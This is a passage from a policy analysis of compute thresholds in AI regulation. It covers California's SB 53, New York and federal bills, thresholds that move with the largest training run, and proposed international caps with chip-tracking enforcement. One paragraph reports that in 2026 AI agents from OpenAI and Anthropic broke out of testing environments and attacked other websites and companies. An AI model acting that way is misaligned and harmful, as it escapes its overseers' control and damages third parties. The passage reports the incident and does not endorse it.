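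SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risk it is meant to prevent as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. The law doesn't connect these figures to the 10^26 threshold, and nobody calculated that a model needs that much training to cause harm on that scale.

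California's legislature said in its findings that it aimed to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day, which may require further legislation.

### California's first reassessment

The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It must recommend whether to change them so that a "frontier model" is one at the frontier of AI development. Taken literally, this favours a higher threshold, since the largest training runs have used well over 10^26 operations.

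The criteria also favour keeping compute as the measure. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Benchmark results do badly on the first criterion because they come after training. The department must also consider international and federal thresholds, and align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

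According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments to the bill replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition with the annual report, which can only make recommendations. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Changing the 10^26 threshold now takes a new act of the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act.

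Arnold and Bernardo had called updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, since without it a law may soon stop covering what lawmakers intended. They recognised that legislators fear giving agencies unlimited discretion, and suggested constraining it with a statement of purpose, fixed review dates and set criteria. California adopted all three constraints but did not give an agency the power to make the updates.

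The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. It had not published its report by August. At that time, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the January due date and no filing.

### The same number in New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Maldonado reports that it combined a similar compute threshold with a $100 million floor on compute costs and also covered distilled models. In March 2026, state lawmakers removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315.

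New York adopted a definition that companies already had to apply in California, but dropped its cost floor and distillation clause. Dropping the cost floor changed little at first, since a 10^26 run cost something like $100 million anyway, though the floor would have mattered more as computation got cheaper. The distillation clause was a bigger loss, because it covered small models that get their ability from much larger ones, and a compute threshold alone can miss such models.

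Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft also used 10^26, according to Maldonado. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that its main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months. The federal rules would last three years unless Congress renewed them, and states could not regulate how companies build AI models during that time.

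The draft was later split into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bills might be recombined for a floor vote in December. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act bases obligations on what a system can do and places heavier duties on companies that train frontier models than on those that only use AI tools.

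The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, takes a different approach to identifying frontier models. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities. Developers of those models can then choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine them before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Benchmarking is closer to the judgement about the system itself that Newsom asked for in 2024. However, a developer cannot work out from public information whether its model will qualify, which would be a serious defect in a binding law but is easier to accept in a voluntary scheme.

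### From one model to two hundred

Maldonado reports that Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover a couple of hundred, and that many of their developers will face audits and paperwork for models that pose no catastrophic risk.

The count of models overstates the burden under the American laws, because one company can release many models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that the federal draft's two tests would cover. If those five release most of the 30 models, the projection mainly means more work for companies that can afford it. Smaller developers above the line would have only California's lighter duties. The EU's Act, by contrast, imposes the full set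 of duties for systemic-risk models on developers that cross its threshold, regardless of revenue.

The revenue test therefore makes an outdated compute threshold less harmful, but it doesn't address the more serious complaint that dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

### What the count leaves out

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made an early case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He contrasted them with American banking rules that treat banks differently according to the capital they hold. Companies generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross a size threshold even if it brings more regulation. But compute is an expense, so developers will already use less of it if they can get the same model, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

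Ball's example was a model from the company Cohere that, he wrote, outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth as many parameters. If both models were trained on the same amount of data, the 6 × N × D rule would put the Cohere model's training compute at about one eighteenth of GPT-4's.

He was right that efficiency would improve quickly, but the leading developers have still passed 10^26 operations because they used much of the compute they saved to train larger models. GPT-5 remains the awkward case for defenders of compute thresholds, because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

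Counts of training compute also leave out the computation a model does after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when they are given more computation. Including this computation would be difficult, since the amount varies from one request to the next and a developer cannot know it before training. Pistillo and colleagues note that a single request takes far less compute than training does, but that all the requests to a popular model can together take several orders of magnitude more. A total for all users would therefore mostly measure popularity, whereas the danger depends on how much computation one user can use on one difficult task.

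Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute is still informative, because a model trained with more compute tends to do better for any given amount of reasoning. That supports using training compute to guess which of two models is stronger, but it is weaker support for a fixed threshold, since the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP now depends partly on how much compute people use to run it.

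### A filter for deciding what to test

The standard defence is that nobody should treat 10^26 as a measure of danger. Transformer's 2024 article argues, as Heim and Koessler do, for using compute only as a first filter and imposing restrictions only if tests find dangerous capabilities. The aim is to catch "anticipated" risks that existing models do not pose but the next ones might, such as serious help with making a biological weapon. If models of a new size turn out to be harmless, regulators can raise the threshold.

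Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would burden start-ups most, because they cannot easily pay for the evaluations. It would also waste much effort on models that could not plausibly be dangerous. Counting users instead would spare small companies, but regulators would have the figure only after release. These drawbacks are a good argument for a cheap first test.

Compute becomes a worse first filter as its link with capability weakens, because it misses capable models that fall below the threshold. Transformer suggested also counting compute used for reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge". The article set aside the question of whether the threshold should eventually rise to keep up with the leaders or fall as dangerous capabilities spread.

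Ball thought both obvious policies were bad. If regulators raised the threshold, the rules would cover only the largest companies, which he believed already took safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities. If regulators kept it at 10^26, they would end up supervising much of the industry.

His confidence in the largest companies now looks misplaced. CalMatters reports that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and carried out cyberattacks on other websites and companies. A threshold that covered only the leading developers would still have covered both companies. The weak point in SB 53 was its reporting rule, which requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or meets one of the law's other narrow conditions. An escaped agent could therefore do considerable damage without triggering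 a report.

### Regulating the developer

If a model's training compute is becoming less informative, a regulator could look at the company instead. In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers that pass a threshold such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company's duties would cover its security, internal experiments and all its models, including small ones that are unusually capable.

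SB 53 shows why this might be useful. A company above the compute and revenue thresholds must assess the risks of its frontier models, but the law only encourages it to report incidents involving models below 10^26 operations. The company may build both kinds of model with the same methods, and an outsider has little reason to think the smaller model is always safer.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because compute tracks risk better than developer size does. Many companies with large revenues build no advanced AI, so a revenue test would not work on its own. Research spending is a better sign, but a company can spend heavily on harmless products, and a small developer can build a dangerous model using methods that others paid to discover. A rule for large developers would address the leading companies' unusual models but not the problem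 of capable small developers.

California's existing law applies its compute threshold to models and its revenue test to companies. The state's next law may focus more on companies. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published expert recommendations that, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would cover a company's research, much of which would not count toward any one model's training total. CalMatters lists no recommendation to change the 10^26 threshold. Legislators can introduce bills from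 7 December.

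## Thresholds tied to the largest training run

Changing California's 10^26 threshold takes a new act of the legislature. A frontier-connected threshold would instead rise by itself with each record training run. Such a rule covers a model if

C ≥ F(t) / 10^d

Here C is the model's training compute, F(t) is the compute used in the largest training run completed by time t, and d is how many orders of magnitude the threshold is below F(t). With d = 1, the rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Erben and colleagues considered this version for the EU.

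If the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a threshold at one-tenth of the record is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule covers a model trained with 10^26. If someone then completes a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the rule no longer covers the 10^26 model, even though the model hasn't changed. Grok 4 is then exactly at the threshold, and the rule will stop covering it when the next record is set.

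How long a model stays covered depends on how fast the record grows. If the record grows by a factor of g each year, a model that sets it stays covered for d / log10(g) years. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, with d = 1, a record holder stays covered for about 1.4 years, and a model trained with a third as much compute for about nine months. Choosing d = 2 adds about 1.4 years to each.

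A regulator could instead classify each model permanently on release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise uses "frontier" for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Under a law of this kind, developers would keep their duties after rivals overtook them, and the number of models under supervision would keep growing.

### A steadier caseload

The number of AI models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. According to Epoch AI, developers trained two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and released over 40 in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports a total of at least 324 by May 2025.

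A moving threshold avoids this if the distribution of training compute relative to the record keeps roughly the same shape. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the record, and developers release 60 notable models a year, a tenth of which meet it. The threshold then covers six new models a year, however large the record becomes. A fixed threshold that started at the same level would also cover the smaller models that passed it as training compute grew. Epoch AI finds that the distribution's shape has been fairly consistent since 2010, with a few models near the record and many far below it, though single years differ enough to change projected counts by up to a factor of two.

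In an April forecast, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to quantify the difference. They used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to see how developers had divided total training compute among models of different sizes. They then projected the total forward, divided it in a similar way and counted the models above each threshold. For example, if 10^27 FLOP goes to models of about 10^26 FLOP each, there are about ten of them. Kumar and Manning ran 1,000 simulations to get a range of outcomes and checked the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023.

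| What the forecast counts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects that 14 to 16 new models a year will use training compute within one order of magnitude of the largest run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a stable number.

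Epoch AI's projection from May 2025 uses the same cut-off of a tenth of the largest run so far, but suggests a less predictable caseload. The historical median is 3 notable models a year. Epoch AI extrapolates growth of 11% a year to project 11 models in 2030. That implies six or seven in 2025, about half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Its conservative scenario has 3 models in 2030 and its aggressive scenario has 56. Epoch AI notes that the aggressive scenario better fits the rapid rise from 2019 to 2024.

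That range is wide, which makes it hard to plan how many evaluators to hire. In the same scenarios, however, between 61 and 528 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so a threshold tied to the largest training run would still create much less work than one fixed at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold will need either more capacity or a threshold that moves.

### The forecast against the count

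The best available check on Kumar and Manning's forecast is Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI compiled it by reviewing releases from large developers, leaderboards and popular downloads. The list has 33 models, plus another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. It covers releases up to the middle of 2025, half a year before the first date in the forecast.

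The forecast looks reasonable so far. The mid-year count of 33 models is already just inside the interval of 32 to 64 for the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-4, the earliest model on the list, in March 2023, so the average pace was a little over one model a month. Another six months at that pace would bring the total to about 40, somewhat under the median of 45. If all 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the mid-year total would be 55, which is also within the interval. The forecast of 77 by the end of 2026 is a harder test because the count would have to more than double in 18 months, and the list doesn't extend far enough to check it.

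The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls 10 speculative. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. The list includes Inflection-2.5 even though its developer's statements implied about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the model used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, which used 10^25 FLOP.

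The moving rule would cover only 6 to 14 of the 33 models on the same list. The largest is Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, so with d = 1 the threshold is 4.6 × 10^25. Six models with numerical estimates reach it: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth (which Meta was still training), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Another eight might reach it but have no numerical estimate.

Grok 4 then raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are both exactly 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small revision to either estimate, or to Grok 4's, would change whether the developers of those two models had extra duties.

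### When nobody knows the record

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run did not change over that period. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, and the threshold would have risen to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers may really have stopped setting records for training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by a researcher at Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. He thought that using that many chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs them to serve users and run experiments.

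Someone may also have completed a larger run without disclosing it. Developers publish fewer training details than they used to, and a rule based on the largest run is only as certain as the estimate of that run's compute. Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "confident" if it is probably right within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. If regulators knew the record only to within a factor of 10, a threshold that should be 5 × 10^25 could end up anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, a wider range than the gap between the European and American thresholds.

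A regulator could require developers to report the size of their largest training runs in confidence. But it has to publish the threshold so that companies know whether they are over it, and with d = 1 anyone can multiply the published threshold by ten to learn the size of the secret run. Rounding the threshold, for example to the nearest half order of magnitude, and updating it once a year would conceal more but make it somewhat less accurate. Runs in other countries are harder to deal with. If the regulator counts them, an unverified claim from a foreign company could raise the threshold enough to exempt domestic models. If it leaves them out, the threshold no longer tracks the world's largest run.

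Even if the compute used in the largest training run is known exactly, that run may not have produced the most capable model. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, may have been close to the threshold or below it because xAI had trained a model with far more compute.

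### Measuring the distance in time

If record training compute grows at a constant rate, a tenth of today's record equals the record from a fixed length of time ago. If it grows fivefold a year, that lag is about 1.4 years. Several definitions of frontier AI use a time lag directly and apply it to performance instead of compute.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if they trail the best performance by at most a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading developers founded in 2023, requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, apply only to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On a strict reading,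 they would not cover the models of a company that was a week behind the leader, so they only make sense if "the most advanced" means a group of models. Like the EU's similar wording, they don't specify how large the group is.

A time lag and a compute ratio can produce very different thresholds when growth is uneven. In September 2026, a one-year lag would set the compute threshold at the September 2025 record, which was still Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. The ratio rule with d = 1 would leave it at 5 × 10^25. During a stall, the lag rule eventually covers only developers who match the leader, while the ratio rule covers more followers as they catch up.

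Proponents of a time lag intend it to apply to performance. Used that way, it would include an efficient model like GPT-5 without any estimate of the model's compute, but it would have the usual drawbacks of benchmark tests.

The exact cut-off matters less given how Brundage and colleagues use the definition. They want independent auditors to examine frontier developers, and they grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve. For frontier AI generally, they recommend a level that matches current best practice. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they want auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. A developer that falls behind would thus move to a lighter audit before leaving the scheme. The audits also cover the whole company, including systems it uses only internally, so a company with a newer frontier model would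 still be audited when an older one no longer counts as frontier.

In August 2026 Maldonado proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to define the frontier in consultation with industry and update the definition regularly. The definition would be based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk rather than on compute. She also wants the frontier category to remain relatively small.

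These two aims can conflict. Suppose the center decides that the relevant capability is giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and two years later a hundred models can do it. The center could keep all hundred in the category, which would no longer be small, or raise the standard and drop models from it that are as dangerous as before. Maldonado's proposal improves on a formula by giving the decision to people who could make it case by case. Congress would still have to tell them which aim comes first.

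### A danger that stays where it was

A model can leave the class without becoming any safer, as it can under the EU's comparison with the most advanced models. In the worked example, the 10^26 model has the same capabilities before and after the rival's run.

Efficiency gains make this worse. If the compute needed to match today's largest model falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, while the line rises fivefold, the ratio of the line to that compute grows 30-fold a year. With d = 1, a new model could match today's largest and stay under the line after about eight months, or about ten months at the older estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain. If the line were instead fixed at a tenth of today's record, this would take roughly 15 months at the sixfold rate and a little over two years at the threefold rate.

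A threshold tied to the largest training run is therefore a poor way to control a known danger. It makes most sense for regulators who have the staff for only about a dozen evaluations a year and want to use them on the newest systems.

F(t) is the largest training run so far, so it can only rise. A competitor's run can therefore remove the duties attached to a company's model but cannot add new ones. This weakens another objection companies might raise, that a competitor's decision changes their legal position. However, if regulators found that they had overestimated the largest run, the threshold would fall and some developers would acquire duties they had not planned for. A rule could prevent this by applying corrections only to future models.

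A single company's large influence on the threshold is harder to defend. If one developer trains a model with 20 times as much compute as anyone else, that model will be the only one the rule covers when d = 1, even if its nearest rivals are still improving quickly. A definition by rank is less sensitive to such a run, which would displace only one model under a top-ten rule. Someone must still choose the rank, though. Epoch AI used the top five in April 2025 and later widened its definition to the top ten.

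### Who gains from hiding a result

Moving targets can discourage the performance they measure. Martin Weitzman analysed this ratchet effect in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), and the textbook case is a factory under Soviet planning. The manager earns a bonus b for each unit of output above the target, but the planner then raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit earns a bonus once and makes every later bonus smaller. If the manager discounts the future at a rate r per period, the extra unit is worth only

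b × r / (r + λ)

With r at 10% and λ at 50%, this is a sixth of the nominal bonus, so the manager has good reason to hold back.

A developer under a frontier-connected threshold is in a different position, because a higher threshold means fewer duties. Suppose company A completes the 5 × 10^27 FLOP run from the worked example, when the previous record was 5 × 10^26. The effects on A and two smaller companies depend on whether regulators find out about the run.

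| Model | If A reports the run | If A hides the run |
|---|---|---|
| A's new model, 5 × 10^27 | Covered | Escapes scrutiny |
| A's older model, 2 × 10^26 | Drops out | Stays covered |
| B's model, 10^26 | Drops out | Stays covered |
| C's model, 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

By hiding the run, A avoids scrutiny of its new model and leaves B with costs that B would otherwise avoid, but A's older model also stays covered. A company that earns most of its money from older models might prefer to announce the new run at once, or even exaggerate it. Nobody would carry out such a run just to raise the threshold, since it would cost about $3.5 billion at Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. An inflated claim costs almost nothing, so regulators would need to verify the company's records before acting on one.

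B cannot move the threshold by hiding its own run, because that run is not the record. It could understate its compute to appear below the threshold, but it would have the same incentive if the threshold were fixed. If the law classifies models only once, on release, and B expects A's announcement in June, B can avoid the duties altogether by postponing a March launch until after the announcement. If the law reviews coverage continuously, waiting saves B only three months of compliance. C gains nothing from hiding or delaying.

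Definitions based on performance give the leader a similar choice. A company that keeps its best model in-house, or lets it do badly on official tests, makes the state of the art look lower than it is. Under the Seoul wording, its rivals' models would then still count as the most advanced, and the commitments would still apply to them. Requiring companies to report large training runs to the regulator before release would remove much of the advantage, provided the rule also covered models they never sell.

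Weitzman's effect would return in full if regulators used the best performance to set the requirements themselves, not only to decide which developers must meet them. For example, if every developer had to match the best safety result so far, a company that did unusually well would make its own next test harder to pass.

### Adding a floor

Regulators could combine a moving line with a fixed floor in two ways. They could cover only models above both. The floor would then exclude only models too small to matter, and because the moving line never falls, it will eventually pass the floor and leave it with no effect. Or regulators could cover any model above either one. This keeps dangerous models covered, but once the moving line passes the floor, the rule works exactly like a fixed threshold and the caseload grows as before.

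A more useful arrangement attaches different duties to the fixed floor and the moving line. For example, every model above 10^26 FLOP could have basic duties, such as incident reporting and protection against theft, while the moving line would determine which models get a full government evaluation. When the record reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the 10^26 model would no longer need a full evaluation but would keep its basic duties. Under Kumar and Manning's median projections, about 81 models would have basic duties by the end of 2028, and officials would evaluate around 15 new ones a year.

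A floor in FLOP would still miss efficient models trained with less compute. Regulators could reduce the problem by adding a floor based on test results. Once evaluators found that a model had a dangerous ability, its developer would have to keep the relevant safeguards until officials judged that defences against that ability were adequate, however many larger models existed by then. Any later model with the same ability would need the same safeguards. This would work only for dangers that evaluators knew how to test for, and only if someone tested the smaller models too.

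## Proposed international caps on training compute

Every threshold described so far leaves a developer free to train a model if it accepts the extra duties. Several proposed international agreements would instead ban training above a certain amount of compute. They are mainly meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all intellectual tasks, before researchers know how to control it. The cap must be low enough to prevent that but high enough to allow useful work.

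### A pause defined by one model

The best-known call for a ceiling is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released the same month. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

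The letter did not define a model's power, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Nine days after publishing it, the Future of Life Institute responded to this objection in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that total training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not specify one.

The same answers described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test. The small but stronger Cohere model in Dean Ball's example would have been allowed under a ban on larger models but not under a ban on more powerful ones. Under the letter's wording, a company also could not have known for sure before training whether a run would break the pause.

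This vagueness was tolerable in an appeal to a handful of companies for six months of restraint, but inspectors enforcing a treaty for years would need a numerical threshold. The Future of Life Institute's later appeals don't give one. Its Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, calls for a ban until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. That condition refers to neither a model nor an amount of compute. The institute's summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, from March 2026, mentions no threshold either.

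### Caps a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI development, four of which specify a compute threshold. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The other three are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

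| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires monitoring or a licence above | Ban compared with Grok 4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1/500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 1/50 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 2 times |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 2 times |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any known training run, while the two lower caps would have stopped many.

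Aguirre explains in a footnote that he chose 10^27 because it was more compute than had been used to train any AI system so far. He adds that a higher or lower number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute. Much like the 10^26 in Biden's executive order, his number was set somewhat above the largest training runs at the time.

He writes that the cap, unless it were quite low, would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would handle those systems through strict legal liability and licensing, and keep the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. He also proposes limiting the computation used to generate a model's output to 10^20 operations per second.

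Aguirre's accounting rules are stricter than most. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total. A developer could not get around the cap by training a series of small models, each on the previous one's output, because the total would keep growing.

Scher and colleagues also assume that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but they conclude that the cap should be below the frontier. They set it at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 methods and want a margin for better methods. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites how capable current models already are.

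They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. They also think it would be risky to wait for clearer signs of danger, because once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone able to run it.

They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels. AI models are harder to scrap because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft treaty therefore leaves existing models in use and limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

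The monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations is high enough that a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, since sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform that many. Models trained with that much compute have also seemed harmless so far. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

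Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 in their discussion of thresholds as a figure that regulatory proposals often use, but they do not derive it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also starts its ban at 10^24 but begins regulating at 10^21.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap just as they do a fixed reporting threshold. To hold capability constant while the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at C₀ has to fall to

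C₀ / r^t

after t years. The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, using three of the published estimates of r. It also gives the number of H100s that could reach each cap in a month if they ran at 40% of their rated speed.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap needed after two years | H100s that could reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 110 |
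| 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 28 |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 |

At the fastest rate, the cap would fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold after about 20 months. Inspectors would then not hear about some of the runs the treaty needed to ban. The four chips in the last row are also fewer than the 16 H100s an owner could keep outside monitored facilities. The monitoring threshold and the 16-chip limit would therefore have to fall along with the cap.

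These rates reflect progress without a treaty. A ban on large training runs should slow the gains, partly because developers could no longer train stronger models for smaller ones to learn from. But smaller models could still learn from the strong models that already exist, so some of the fast catch-up would probably continue.

Regulators would also have to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts track these gains and let regulators act quickly on its advice. They suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought of. They accept them for the more modest purpose of measuring efficiency, but still want a substantial safety margin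 because the tests are imprecise.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues allows faster changes than the European or Californian rules. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the council's first two members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. If either government refused, the old, looser cap would return. The treaty would be safer if emergency reductions stayed in force until both governments agreed to reverse them, though they might not sign on those terms.

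### Finding the computers

Scher and colleagues want a compute cap to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered worries about foreign rivals by saying that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up, but that reply would be much less convincing today.

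Somebody could secretly break a global cap on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing illegal use of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cap is lowered.

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One with 1,000 H100s can use cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

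The lowest cap is the hardest to enforce. A 10^27 FLOP training run would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly ten months, at a site that would be difficult to hide. A 10^24 FLOP run needs only 1,000 H100s for a month, so even without efficiency gains, someone could break the lowest cap at a site that satellites might miss.

The number of places to check also grows as the cap falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly the power that 100 H100s need. These figures count only known data centres. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smaller data centres, so a hidden site would not stand out in power records.

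Scher and colleagues would use inspections as well as satellites. Their proposed treaty gives countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would have continuous access. Governments would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and they expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. About a thousand of those chips could be enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run.

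### Banning research to keep the cap steady

Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly if fewer people were looking for better methods. They concede this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that steady gains of 3 times a year would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and that governments might be unable to monitor those computers and should not want to.

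Sudden improvements in algorithms worry them more because regulators would get little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. An approach unlike today's deep learning might need so little compute that it would fall below any cap.

They would have governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research.

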